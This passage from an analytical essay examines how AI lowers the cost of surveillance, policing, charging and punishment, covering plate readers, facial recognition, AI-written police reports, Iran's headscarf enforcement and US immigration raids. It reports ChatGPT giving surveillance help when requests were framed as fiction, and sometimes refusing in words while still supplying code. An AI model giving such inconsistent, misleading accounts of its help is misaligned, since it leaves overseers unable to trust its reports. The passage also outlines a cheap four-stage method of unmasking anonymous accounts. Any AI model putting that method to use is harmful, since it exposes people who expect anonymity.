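The studies measured crimes, arrests, solved cases and recovered cars, so they offer little evidence on the argument about discretionary stops. In principle, an alert about a particular stolen car gives an officer a better reason to stop its driver than a hunch does. But *Whren* still allows officers to stop anyone who commits a traffic violation, so the police could make stops based on alerts in addition to the stops they already make.

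The Cato Institute accepts that the certainty of arrest deters crime but denies that cameras make policing less punitive, partly because a misread plate can lead officers to stop an innocent driver at gunpoint. Its main objection is that constant observation makes people less free. It asks Lehman to imagine a police camera pointed at his front door, which might prevent a burglary but would also record his deliveries, his dog walks and his children leaving for school. Cato adds that a government could prevent all crime only by confining everyone, so a free society has to accept some risk.

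Lehman does not propose to prevent all crime, and he concedes that the loss of privacy is real. In a passage quoted in *The Flock surveillance cameras debate* (Saul, 2026), he says that giving up the benefits of plate readers to protect privacy would be "unwarranted" absolutism. He would keep the cameras but limit how long police can store the data, require a record of every search and penalize misuse. Reason Foundation also opposes a ban, but it thinks his safeguards leave too much to the police, and it would require warrants.

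Lehman's answer is more convincing as an argument against a ban than as a reply to doubts about his evidence. He says only that the cameras "probably" reduce crime, and Reason Foundation considers even that claim too strong. If the cameras deter little crime, even a small loss of privacy may not be worth it.

Legislators could secure part of the bargain by writing milder penalties into the laws that authorize cameras. New York State did this in 2013, when it allowed New York City to use speed cameras but capped the fine at $50 and added no points to the driver's license. But the city has since issued millions of these tickets a year, far more than officers could have written by hand.

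Prison sentences have been harder to reduce. American crime fell sharply from the early 1990s, yet the number of people in state and federal prisons kept growing until 2009. Stuntz's argument that legislators win votes by adding crimes, and seldom by removing them, helps explain why. San Francisco began installing its plate readers in 2024, and that November California voters approved longer sentences for some repeat thieves.

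## How cheap and how accurate automated analysis has become

An AI system can now find the real name behind some anonymous online accounts for a few dollars each. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose names they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames from the profiles but left details such as employers and interests.

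They gave each profile to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for 86. It therefore identified 67% of all the people correctly (its *recall*), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its *precision*). Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so a government could run 10,000 profiles for at most $40,000. Investigators paid $50 an hour would cost $1.5 million if they spent three hours on each profile.

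People who link to their LinkedIn pages are easy to identify because they are not trying to hide. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%. The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of its interviews with scientists about their use of AI. These scientists had some reason to expect anonymity. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not fully verify them.

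### Matching accounts in bulk

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a four-stage process. A model first summarizes what each account reveals about its owner. Software then finds the accounts with the most similar summaries. A stronger model compares these candidates and picks one, or none. Finally, the system ranks its guesses by confidence, so a user who wants few errors can discard the doubtful ones.

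In one test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, it found 45% of them. An older method, developed to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart and treated each half as a separate account. The system matched about a third of the pairs at the same precision.

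It did much worse when it had only people's comments about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who post a lot under one name therefore run a much higher risk of being matched than people who post occasionally.

More candidates also make the task harder. On the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Extending that trend, the researchers projected recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million.

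All these tests assumed that every person had an account somewhere in the pool, which a real agency often couldn't be sure of. If it wanted to know which of a city's teachers wrote some anonymous posts, most of the people posting would not be teachers there, and any match for them would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, their method would find 9% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

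That estimate is weak because it rests on a small test. To reach 90% precision, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such accounts. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, they would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no errors, but only about 4% of the matches would be right.

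The study has other limits, which could make it overstate or understate what a government could do. The test subjects were probably easier to identify than people who try to hide, and some of the posts may have been in the models' training data. But developers have since released stronger models, and a government could add records that the researchers did not have. A name that is 90% likely to be right is also a good enough lead for a government to ask the website for the account's login records. The researchers doubt that AI companies can block this use of their models, because each stage looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

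### Asking a chatbot to design the system

An agency also needs people who can build surveillance tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how much of that expertise a free chatbot supplies, using 110 requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half the requests stated the task in plain language, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of those 55. The other half used known tricks for getting around refusals, such as presenting the task as fiction, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 40 of 55. Because the two halves contained different requests, the difference in results does not show how much the tricks helped.

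The table covers first attempts at all 110 requests.

| Subject of the request | Requests | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that combine several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 92% |
| Camera networks, checkpoints and other physical equipment | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating a person | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or immigration status | 16 | 69% |
| Code for monitoring tools | 17 | 65% |
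| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

ChatGPT treated most requests about equipment as routine engineering questions, including one for hidden microphones in an apartment building. It also wrote a program to record a chat group secretly and rank its most influential members. It was more likely to refuse when a request openly concerned propaganda or censorship, but some refusals still included help. When asked about suppressing a protest, it declined to help but then described how a government would identify the organizers. In three cases it refused in words but still supplied code for a narrower version of the task. Retrying failed requests produced a fourth such answer. Two standard automated tests of harmful output rated all four answers as harmless or nearly so.

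Hussain scored the answers by reading them and did not compare them with web search results. Many of the requests also have legitimate uses, since cities plan camera networks openly. A large intelligence service has engineers who could do this work without help, so the gain is greater for a small police department or a poor state. But skilled users save time too. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, apparently from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests abroad.

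### Searching video by description

Many American police departments now run real-time crime centers, where staff watch linked cameras along with license plate readers and gunshot detectors. Officers there once had to watch hours of footage to find a particular person. The law review article *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* explains that video analytics software now does much of that work. Developers train the software on large collections of images to recognize people, vehicles, clothing and bags in each frame. It labels and indexes what it finds, so an officer can search for every white van or every man with an umbrella.

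This lets police follow someone before they know who he is. Suppose a man in a red hat leaves a march. An officer can search the neighboring cameras for the hat, follow him for ten blocks and see him get into a car. The license plate then leads to the car's owner. The officer can also search earlier footage to see where the man came from and whom he met on the way.

Police can also set alerts for a gun, an abandoned backpack, or movement in an empty park at 2 a.m. Alerts about behavior are less reliable than alerts about objects, because the software can have trouble telling a fight from a bear hug.

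The number of linked cameras matters as much as the software. Police in Chicago can access more than 32,000 cameras, and Fusus sells a system that connects private cameras to police cameras. At Patel's estimate of $315 per camera, interpreting Chicago's footage would cost about $10 million a year.

### Face recognition on the street

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watch list of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police use it from vans parked on busy streets, with officers standing nearby. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than three million faces in about 200 deployments, according to the force's annual report. The system produced about 2,000 alerts, and the police counted ten of them as false, or 0.0003% of the faces scanned. The alerts led to 962 arrests.

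That very low error rate counts only false alerts, since nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure how often the system misses people, Britain's National Physical Laboratory sent volunteers past the force's cameras in 2023. At one setting, the system recognized 89% of those on the watch list. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list had 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 when it had 1,000, because each passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on a longer list. A stricter setting reduces false alerts but misses more of the people the police want.

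Errors also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were black. The laboratory later tested different software, which British police use to search custody photographs, and found a much larger gap. According to results the government published in December 2025, at one setting the software returned a false match in 5.5% of searches for black people who were not in the database, compared with 0.04% for white people. *The Guardian* reported that police leaders had ordered a stricter setting to reduce the bias, then reversed the order after forces complained of losing leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

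### Ten million people and a thousand suspects

Even with a low error rate, most of a system's alerts can be wrong if few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose police scan 10 million people to find 1,000, using a system that detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,999 false positives, so only about 8% of its alerts would be right.

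In general, if *w* of *n* people are wanted, *d* is the share of them that the system detects and *f* is its false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are right is

*dw* / (*dw* + *f*(*n* − *w*)).

The next table keeps detection at 90% and replaces the 0.1% with the rates measured in London. The last column assumes that a person spends five minutes reviewing each alert.

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share correct | Hours of review |
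|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% | 908 |
| One in 6,000 | 900 | 1,667 | 35% | 214 |
| One in 60,000 | 900 | 167 | 84% | 89 |
| 0.0003% | 900 | 30 | 97% | 78 |

Opponents of facial recognition often use examples like the one in the first row, but the best current systems do far better when they search a short list in good conditions. London's rate might not hold for a whole country's cameras, many of which are poorly lit or placed. Searching for a million people instead of a thousand would also raise the rate.

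A second check helps the weaker system most. Suppose a person reviews each of its 10,899 alerts, keeping 95% of the correct ones and rejecting 95% of the wrong ones. That leaves 855 correct alerts and 500 wrong ones, so 63% are now correct. The review costs about $45,000 at $50 an hour, which is cheap for a single search. If police scanned as many people every day, they would need 114 reviewers a day working eight-hour shifts.

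But the resemblance that caused the software's error may also mislead the reviewer. If the reviewer rejects only half of the wrong alerts, 5,000 wrong ones remain, and only 15% of the remaining alerts are right. A better check uses different evidence, such as a work schedule or a bank record showing where the person was. At two hours each, checking every original alert this way would cost $1.1 million. Checking only the 1,355 that remain after the more successful five-minute review would cost about $135,000.

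Software could do some of this cheaply by comparing each alert with the person's phone location. That would reduce the errors but also give the government a reason to collect everyone's location.

### Misread plates and old records

License plate readers also produce many false alerts because few passing cars are stolen. Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. In Roseville, California, the company sent police 1,427 alerts over two years about cars flagged as stolen or used in a felony. The cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026).

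By the fall of 2026 the institute had listed 36 incidents since 2018 involving errors with fixed license plate readers. Officers had pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two thirds of the 27 incidents it analyzed. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

Machine misreads caused only about a third of the errors. In most of the others, officers entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system had found. Police in San Diego were looking for a red Alfa Romeo but did not have its plate number. They searched by the car's appearance and found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away during the attempted carjacking they were investigating. They arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

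The institute is suing cities over these cameras. It found 36 incidents in eight years, a tiny number beside 20 billion scans a month, but it drew them from news reports and court records, so it missed drivers who never complained publicly. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes a separate six-month investigation that verified more than a dozen cases of wrongful stops or misuse. Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the institute found that regularly publishes its errors. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert.

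The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale. It covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210.6 million scans. Axon cameras inside patrol cars flagged 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen cars and made 74 arrests.

In another 161 cases, the officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen, an error that a better camera would not prevent. There was about one such alert for every two cars recovered. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General points to slow record updates, which can leave a car on the stolen-vehicle list after its owner has it back.

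The inspectors warn that their data are incomplete. For most flagged plates, officers recorded no action or did not choose an option, and for 1,182 alerts the recorded action did not match what had happened. Without complete and accurate records of what followed its alerts, the department cannot say how often they were wrong.

### Angela Lipps

On July 14, 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, 50, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent more than five months in custody before her release in December.

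The software may have correctly matched Lipps to a photograph on a fake identity card that someone else used. Police in the neighboring city of West Fargo had run photographs from fake cards through facial recognition, which led them to Lipps, and they passed her name to detectives in Fargo. The detectives, who were looking for the woman using the card, wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also run the banks' surveillance photographs. As the Fargo police chief explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the person using a fake card need not be the person pictured on it.

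A Fargo detective did compare photographs of Lipps with the suspect as a second check, and thought they matched. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, nobody contacted her before the arrest, and her bank records later placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. A few hours' work checking those records could have cleared her. West Fargo's police had the same match in a similar case but decided that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

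In March 2026 the chief apologized for his department's mistakes, but not to Lipps, and barred his officers from using other departments' facial recognition. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she sued for $10 million in September. In early December the city asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The ACLU lists more than a dozen Americans whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches.

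Chrisanna Elser's summons in the Colorado package case was also based on an accurate record, which the officer treated as proof that she was the thief. Reason Foundation suggests that plate readers can give officers a false sense of certainty. If so, more accurate systems could make this mistake more common, because officers who rarely see the software fail have less reason to look for other evidence.

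### Who pays for a wrong alert

When a government must prove its cases, false alerts take up staff time, lead to weak cases that prosecutors lose or drop, and may result in lawsuits from people wrongly arrested. If only 8% of alerts are correct, these problems may make a search not worth running. Accurate software removes some of this restraint because the government can find more of the people it wants with fewer reviewers.

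Even in the United States, the restraint is weaker early in the legal process than late in it. Police can stop a driver on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest, and prosecutors don't have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt until trial. Lipps lost five months without a trial. Many of the drivers in the incidents that the Institute for Justice lists faced guns or jail before anyone had to prove anything.

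If officials can punish people without proof, a wrong alert causes them few problems. In Xinjiang, a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform picks out people whose behavior the authorities consider suspicious. Official documents published by journalists in 2019 show that it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps, without any court having to consider whether the system was right, and formally detained 706 on criminal grounds.

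Such a government may not need accurate alerts to frighten people. If it detained everyone flagged in the first search of 10 million people, more than nine in ten detainees would be people it was not looking for. But a wanted person would face a 90% risk of detention, compared with 0.1% for anyone else, so people would still have a strong reason to avoid whatever puts someone on the list.

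## Whether AI also lowers the cost of charging, punishing and using force

Of all the parts of an arrest, AI companies have tried hardest to speed up the paperwork. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report, which the officer then corrects and signs. Hundreds of American departments use the program, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). In its publicity, Axon quoted an officer who said the program cut the time spent on reports by 82%.

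### Police reports

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested that claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly gave Draft One to 42 patrol officers and had 43 others write reports as usual. They used timestamps in the department's records system to time 755 reports from opening to submission. Reports had previously taken 55 minutes on average, and Draft One made no significant difference. An analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. The trial was designed to detect a saving of ten minutes, so it could have missed a smaller one. Nearly half the officers with the program said it had saved them time.

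The trial used a 2024 model, and officers learned the program from a 17-minute video. Newer models write better drafts, but officers who have to vouch for a report must still check it against what happened. According to EFF, a digital rights group, police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved. Other departments are happier with it. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, told KQED that reports took eight minutes with the program and 23 without it. The department produced those figures itself, and officers may have used the program for simpler incidents.

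Results for other programs also conflict. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the system's developers, says officers who used the system reported saving about 22 minutes per report, or 42%. In Hertfordshire, England, police tried a program that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) estimated that it added 18.5 minutes per incident. The program produced a draft in two or three minutes, but early versions invented details such as clear weather and a quiet street. In one case, an officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand, while the program wrote that he had taken it and ended the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, who evaluated only the first version, called the evidence on productivity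 inconclusive. Officers' experiences varied widely, and extra checking offset some of the time saved by faster drafting.

The video interviews themselves saved far more time. An interview took 43 minutes of police time, compared with four hours and 18 minutes for an incident that officers attended in person. Police still went in person to the urgent cases, which explains some of the gap.

Even by the favorable estimates, officers would not save enough time to make many more arrests. If an arrest takes eight hours, saving 22 minutes on each would let the same officers make 5% more arrests. Cutting the time spent on an average Manchester report by 82% would let them make 10% more. Adding 18.5 minutes, as in Hertfordshire, would mean 4% fewer arrests.

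A worse report could also take up time later. Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which ones AI had helped write. The supervisors could not tell the two kinds apart, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, while approving them at the same rate. One of the researchers, quoted by the ACLU, estimated that AI assistance would move an average report from the 50th to the 36th percentile for accuracy. Draft One works only from sound, so it cannot detect a knife on the table unless someone mentions it. EFF also found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a finished report the officer wrote, which makes errors hard to trace.

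### Evidence and charging

AI is more useful to prosecutors and detectives who have too much evidence to read. A phone can hold a terabyte of data, a South Carolina sheriff says in The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence*. His office sorts such data with a program that at least a dozen agencies use. According to the R Street Institute's *unlocking the full potential of body cameras with artificial intelligence*, police in Spokane, Washington, calculated that blurring a person or object in a video takes 11 minutes of staff time per minute of footage. An hour of video therefore takes 11 hours and costs about $500, and software could do much of that work.

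The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, treats using AI to find evidence differently from using it to judge evidence. In 2024 it refused to accept reports written with AI. Its deputy chief, Daniel Clark, is more comfortable with software that searches video for a red jacket or jail calls for the word "gun", because a person can check whether the caller said "gum". He worries more about programs that suggest whom to charge and with what. Bartholomew (2026), in *Clackamas County District Attorney's office looks to spend on new AI tools*, describes his views and a proposed $2 million, ten-year Oregon contract for AI evidence tools.

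Companies already sell programs that draft charges and legal memos, and promise that these will cut a day's work to an hour. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, had a ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 memos based on real police reports of common low-level offenses. They were looking for racial bias, but found instead that the model consistently recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal, when the police had clearly violated the Constitution, or when the researchers asked it to take the side of the defense. Prosecutors who followed its advice would drop fewer weak cases than they do now.

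Choosing a charge also involves judgments that the charging document does not record. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, an essay in The New Atlantis, describes a case from Albuquerque, New Mexico, in which someone in a car opened fire near a sheriff's deputy. The video did not show the gunman and no bullet had hit the deputy's car, so jurors might have doubted that he meant to kill. The prosecutor therefore chose aggravated assault over attempted murder. Chatbots given a news report of the shooting may recommend different charges and invent evidence. The essay's main objection is that a chatbot cannot sign a charge and defend it, as a prosecutor must. This is a good reason for a democracy to keep people in charge of prosecutions, but a government that would prefer not to answer for its charges might see the chatbot's lack of accountability as an advantage.

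Careless use of AI has already had consequences for American prosecutors. One resigned after filing a brief with quotations that AI had made up, and Georgia's supreme court disciplined another over false citations, according to the National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (2026).

If drafting takes an hour instead of a day, an office that can prepare 50 cases a month could prepare 400. The courts could not try that many, but they rarely have to, because nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant facing a well-written charge and an overloaded public defender's office may plead guilty even if the state could not have tried him. So AI could greatly reduce the work needed to convict people, even if trials take as much work as before. Public defenders could use the same tools to find weaknesses in the evidence, if they have the money and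 the data.

### Fines without officers

Speed cameras lowered the cost of punishing drivers long before language models existed, partly because legislators changed what the government has to prove. An officer who pulls over a speeding car can see who is driving, but a camera usually records only the plate. Many American laws therefore treat a camera ticket as a civil penalty against the car's owner, with no points on anyone's license. A company uses software to match the plate to an address, then mails the bill. If the owner ignores it, the government can add a late fee, block the car's registration or seize the car. New York City can clamp a car once its owner has more than $350 in overdue judgments for parking and camera tickets.

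Courts can reverse this saving. In 2015 Missouri's supreme court struck down traffic-camera laws that presumed a car's owner was driving and made the owner prove otherwise.

Baltimore's experience shows that an officer's review may do little to prevent errors when cameras generate thousands of tickets. Maryland required a police officer to swear to each ticket. In 2011 the city found that about 2,000 red-light tickets carried the signature of an officer who had died the year before. In 2012 its speed cameras issued roughly 700,000 tickets at $40 each. *The Baltimore Sun* later obtained a secret audit that estimated an error rate of more than 10%, which would mean at least 70,000 wrong tickets and $2.8 million in fines. One speeding ticket went to a driver whose car was stopped at a red light. Drivers could contest a ticket in court, but as with the defendants in Feeley's study, this often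 cost more than paying the fine. The city shut the cameras down in 2013 and started again with new contractors four years later.

AI extends automatic fines to offenses that an officer once had to see. In New South Wales, Australia, cameras photograph drivers through the windshield, and software picks out those who seem to be holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. People review the selected pictures before the state sends a fine.

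Voters can still object to automated enforcement. Vandals repeatedly cut down a speed camera on Toronto's Parkside Drive, and in November 2025 Ontario banned speed cameras after its premier called them a cash grab.

Governments can also automate penalties without using cameras. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in benefit claims. It treated many as fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. When the agency reviewed 22,427 of these computer-only decisions, it found 93% were wrong. Years of litigation ended in a $20 million settlement.

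Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that automation makes such decisions cheaper but gives people less notice and less chance to contest them. In her example, a disabled woman in West Virginia had her yearly care budget cut from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a secret formula. A federal court sided with her because the contractor had not explained which factors counted or how it had reached its result. Automated penalties would cost more if every agency had to give each person such an explanation.

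### Iran's text messages

Iran uses a similar method against women who ride in cars without a headscarf. The morality police used to stop them in the street. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died in morality police custody, and the protests that followed made street arrests politically damaging. In April 2023 the national police turned to cameras.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 on Nazer, an app that lets police officers and approved members of the public report a woman's uncovered hair by entering the time, place and license plate. The system then texts the car's registered owner a warning that police will impound the vehicle if the offense continues. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to taxis, public transport and ambulances. The mission also found that the authorities had used drones to watch for women with uncovered hair in Tehran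 and the south, and face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.

Figures that the police announced in June 2023, which Amnesty International later published, cover the first two months of the campaign:

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Warnings by text message | almost 1,000,000 |
| Text messages ordering owners not to drive for a set period | 133,174 |
| Repeat offenders referred to the courts | more than 4,000 |
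| Cars confiscated | 2,000 |

Police confiscated about one car for every 500 warnings. Confiscation requires an officer, a tow truck and a parking lot, whereas police can order an owner not to drive by text message, and the owner carries out the order. If the car belongs to a woman's father or husband, the message also gives him a reason to make her comply. Confiscations later rose, and by March 2024 Amnesty was reporting tens of thousands.

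The campaign punished many women, but in 2025 large numbers in Tehran were still going out bareheaded. Parliament had passed a much harsher law, with heavy fines and long prison terms, but the government suspended it in December 2024, just before it was due to take effect. President Masoud Pezeshkian had warned that it could cause unrest. Penalties were easy to impose, but enforcing an unpopular rule on millions of people was still politically risky.

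### China's debtor blacklist

Since 2013 China's courts have kept a public list of people who have not obeyed a judgment, most often an order to repay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to costly private schools. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2023 that the list held about 8.5 million people and that they could also lose access to mobile payment apps. Because passengers need an identity number to buy a ticket, the booking system can block the sale without involving the police. The authorities said they had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets by the end of 2018.

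China has no national score that rises when a citizen visits his parents and falls when he jaywalks or criticizes the party, though foreign accounts often describe the debtor list as part of one. Some towns tried points systems, most of which offered small rewards and had little effect, and the company behind the Alipay payment app ran a voluntary score. The social credit system is mainly a collection of separate blacklists and records, many of them about companies. Tokson's description of regimes that score individuals for loyalty fits the trustworthiness rankings in Xinjiang better than it fits the debtor list.

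People go on the debtor list only after a court judgment, so the state still has to pay to prove the case. But if the courts serve political ends, the list can too. The investigative journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case and was put on the list after a court rejected his apology as insincere. In 2017 he found that he could not buy a plane ticket.

### Losing a visa, a bank account or a job

Governments can also hurt people by canceling something they depend on. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration listed more than 6,000 living immigrants in its database of dead people. Banks and employers rely on that database, and the Trump administration hoped the immigrants would leave the country once they could no longer work or use a bank account.

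The same spring, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database. An official told a court that 10 to 20 employees had done the work and found about 6,400 matches. The government then canceled thousands of students' immigration records, which put their right to stay in doubt. Some matches came from charges that courts had dismissed, such as a Utah doctoral student's citation for catching too many fish. Students sued across the country, dozens of judges ruled for them, and the government restored the records within weeks. A small staff had been enough to threaten thousands of students' status, but defending those decisions in court would have required far more lawyers than the government was willing to assign.

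A leak or a tip leaves even less for a court to review. In 1964 the FBI mailed Martin Luther King Jr. a tape of secret recordings from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Its agents also sent anonymous letters to activists' employers and spouses in that period. Bugging, listening and searching for something embarrassing were the expensive part. If a model can read a person's records for $30, based on the prices used earlier for a list of 1,000 critics, an official can look for a damaging secret about almost anyone and send it to an employer for nothing.

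Officials may not need to uncover a secret to get someone punished. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, Vice President JD Vance urged people to call the employers of anyone they saw celebrating it. Many Americans lost their jobs over their posts. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech, but public encouragement is harder to challenge than a threat, and an anonymous tip is even harder to challenge.

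### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Immigration enforcement in the United States is a good test of whether data or manpower sets the limit, because the government greatly expanded both. In April 2025 ICE gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps choose people for deportation and track their cases. Agents received a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from photos of their faces. ICE also gained access to Medicaid records and asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The tax agency could match only about 47,000, or 4%, and a federal judge later ruled the sharing unlawful.

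The larger change was in money and staff. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years, including about $45 billion for detention, on top of a yearly budget of about $10 billion. The table uses figures from ICE and the Department of Homeland Security.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests per day | about 310 (fiscal year 2024) | about 1,000 (autumn 2025) |
| People in detention | about 40,000 (January 2025) | about 70,000 (January 2026) |
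| Officers and agents | 10,000 (January 2025) | 22,000 (January 2026) |

Stephen Miller, the White House adviser in charge of the policy, had demanded 3,000 arrests a day. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million unauthorized immigrants lived in the United States in 2023. At 1,000 arrests a day, arresting them all would take about 38 years.

A lack of detention space explains part of the shortfall. If each person stays 50 days, 70,000 beds are enough for 1,400 new people a day, and 3,000 a day would need 150,000 beds. The immigration courts had more than three million pending cases, and the administration had dismissed or lost about a hundred of their judges. It tried to avoid the courts by extending fast-track deportation without a hearing to people arrested far from the border, but a federal judge blocked that in August 2025. The government also stopped letting many detainees ask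 for release on bond, which pressured them to give up their cases and leave but kept beds full.

A lack of better data seldom held the agents back. Many arrests took place in jails, at immigration court hearings and in the parking lots of hardware stores where day laborers wait for work, and none of these required a sophisticated database. The tools probably helped agents find particular people and check identities in the street. But arrests tripled in a year when the government also moved thousands of agents from other duties to immigration work, and nobody has separated the software's effect from that of the added staff.

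In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during a large operation in Minneapolis. At least six federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned after the Justice Department pressed for an investigation of Good's widow. In February, after weeks of protest, the administration said it would end the operation. The government had used money to overcome much of the practical limit on arrests within a year, but it still depended on employees who could quit and on a public that could see what its agents did.

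### Soldiers who hesitate

A ruler who wants to seize power by force has to persuade thousands of police officers and soldiers to obey, and Tokson fears that automation will remove this dependence on them. If machines do most of the work, the ruler needs to persuade far fewer people, and in the extreme case one person in control of the machines could dominate an area without any allies. Replacing people with machines also leaves fewer people who might report abuses to journalists. Suppose each person involved in a secret crime has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given month, independently of the others. With 2,000 officers, there is an 86% chance that at least one will expose it that month. With 20 operators, the chance is 2%.

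The failure of martial law in South Korea in December 2024 is Tokson's main example of what would be lost. At the National Assembly, an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. The soldier pulled it free and aimed it at her, but he retreated when she asked whether he felt no shame. Commanders later testified that President Yoon had told them to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

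East Germany is an even better example because its leaders had excellent information. The Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers. On October 9, 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government. The authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, though some militiamen had refused to turn out, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The leadership in Berlin gave no clear order, and the local commanders pulled their men back. A month later, after a confused announcement about travel, crowds pressed against a checkpoint at the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer on duty, opened the gate because he could not get clear instructions from his superiors.

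But soldiers often do fire on protesters. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him and later sent him to prison, and in early June other troops killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Refusal protects people best when many soldiers hesitate at once and their superiors disagree with each other. A ruler who can bring in other troops may still be able to use force.

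Tokson also assumes that machines will obey completely. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does. Kolt quotes him in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) but thinks this is becoming less true, because AI agents that pursue complex goals on their own leave their programmers with less control.

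### What police robots can do

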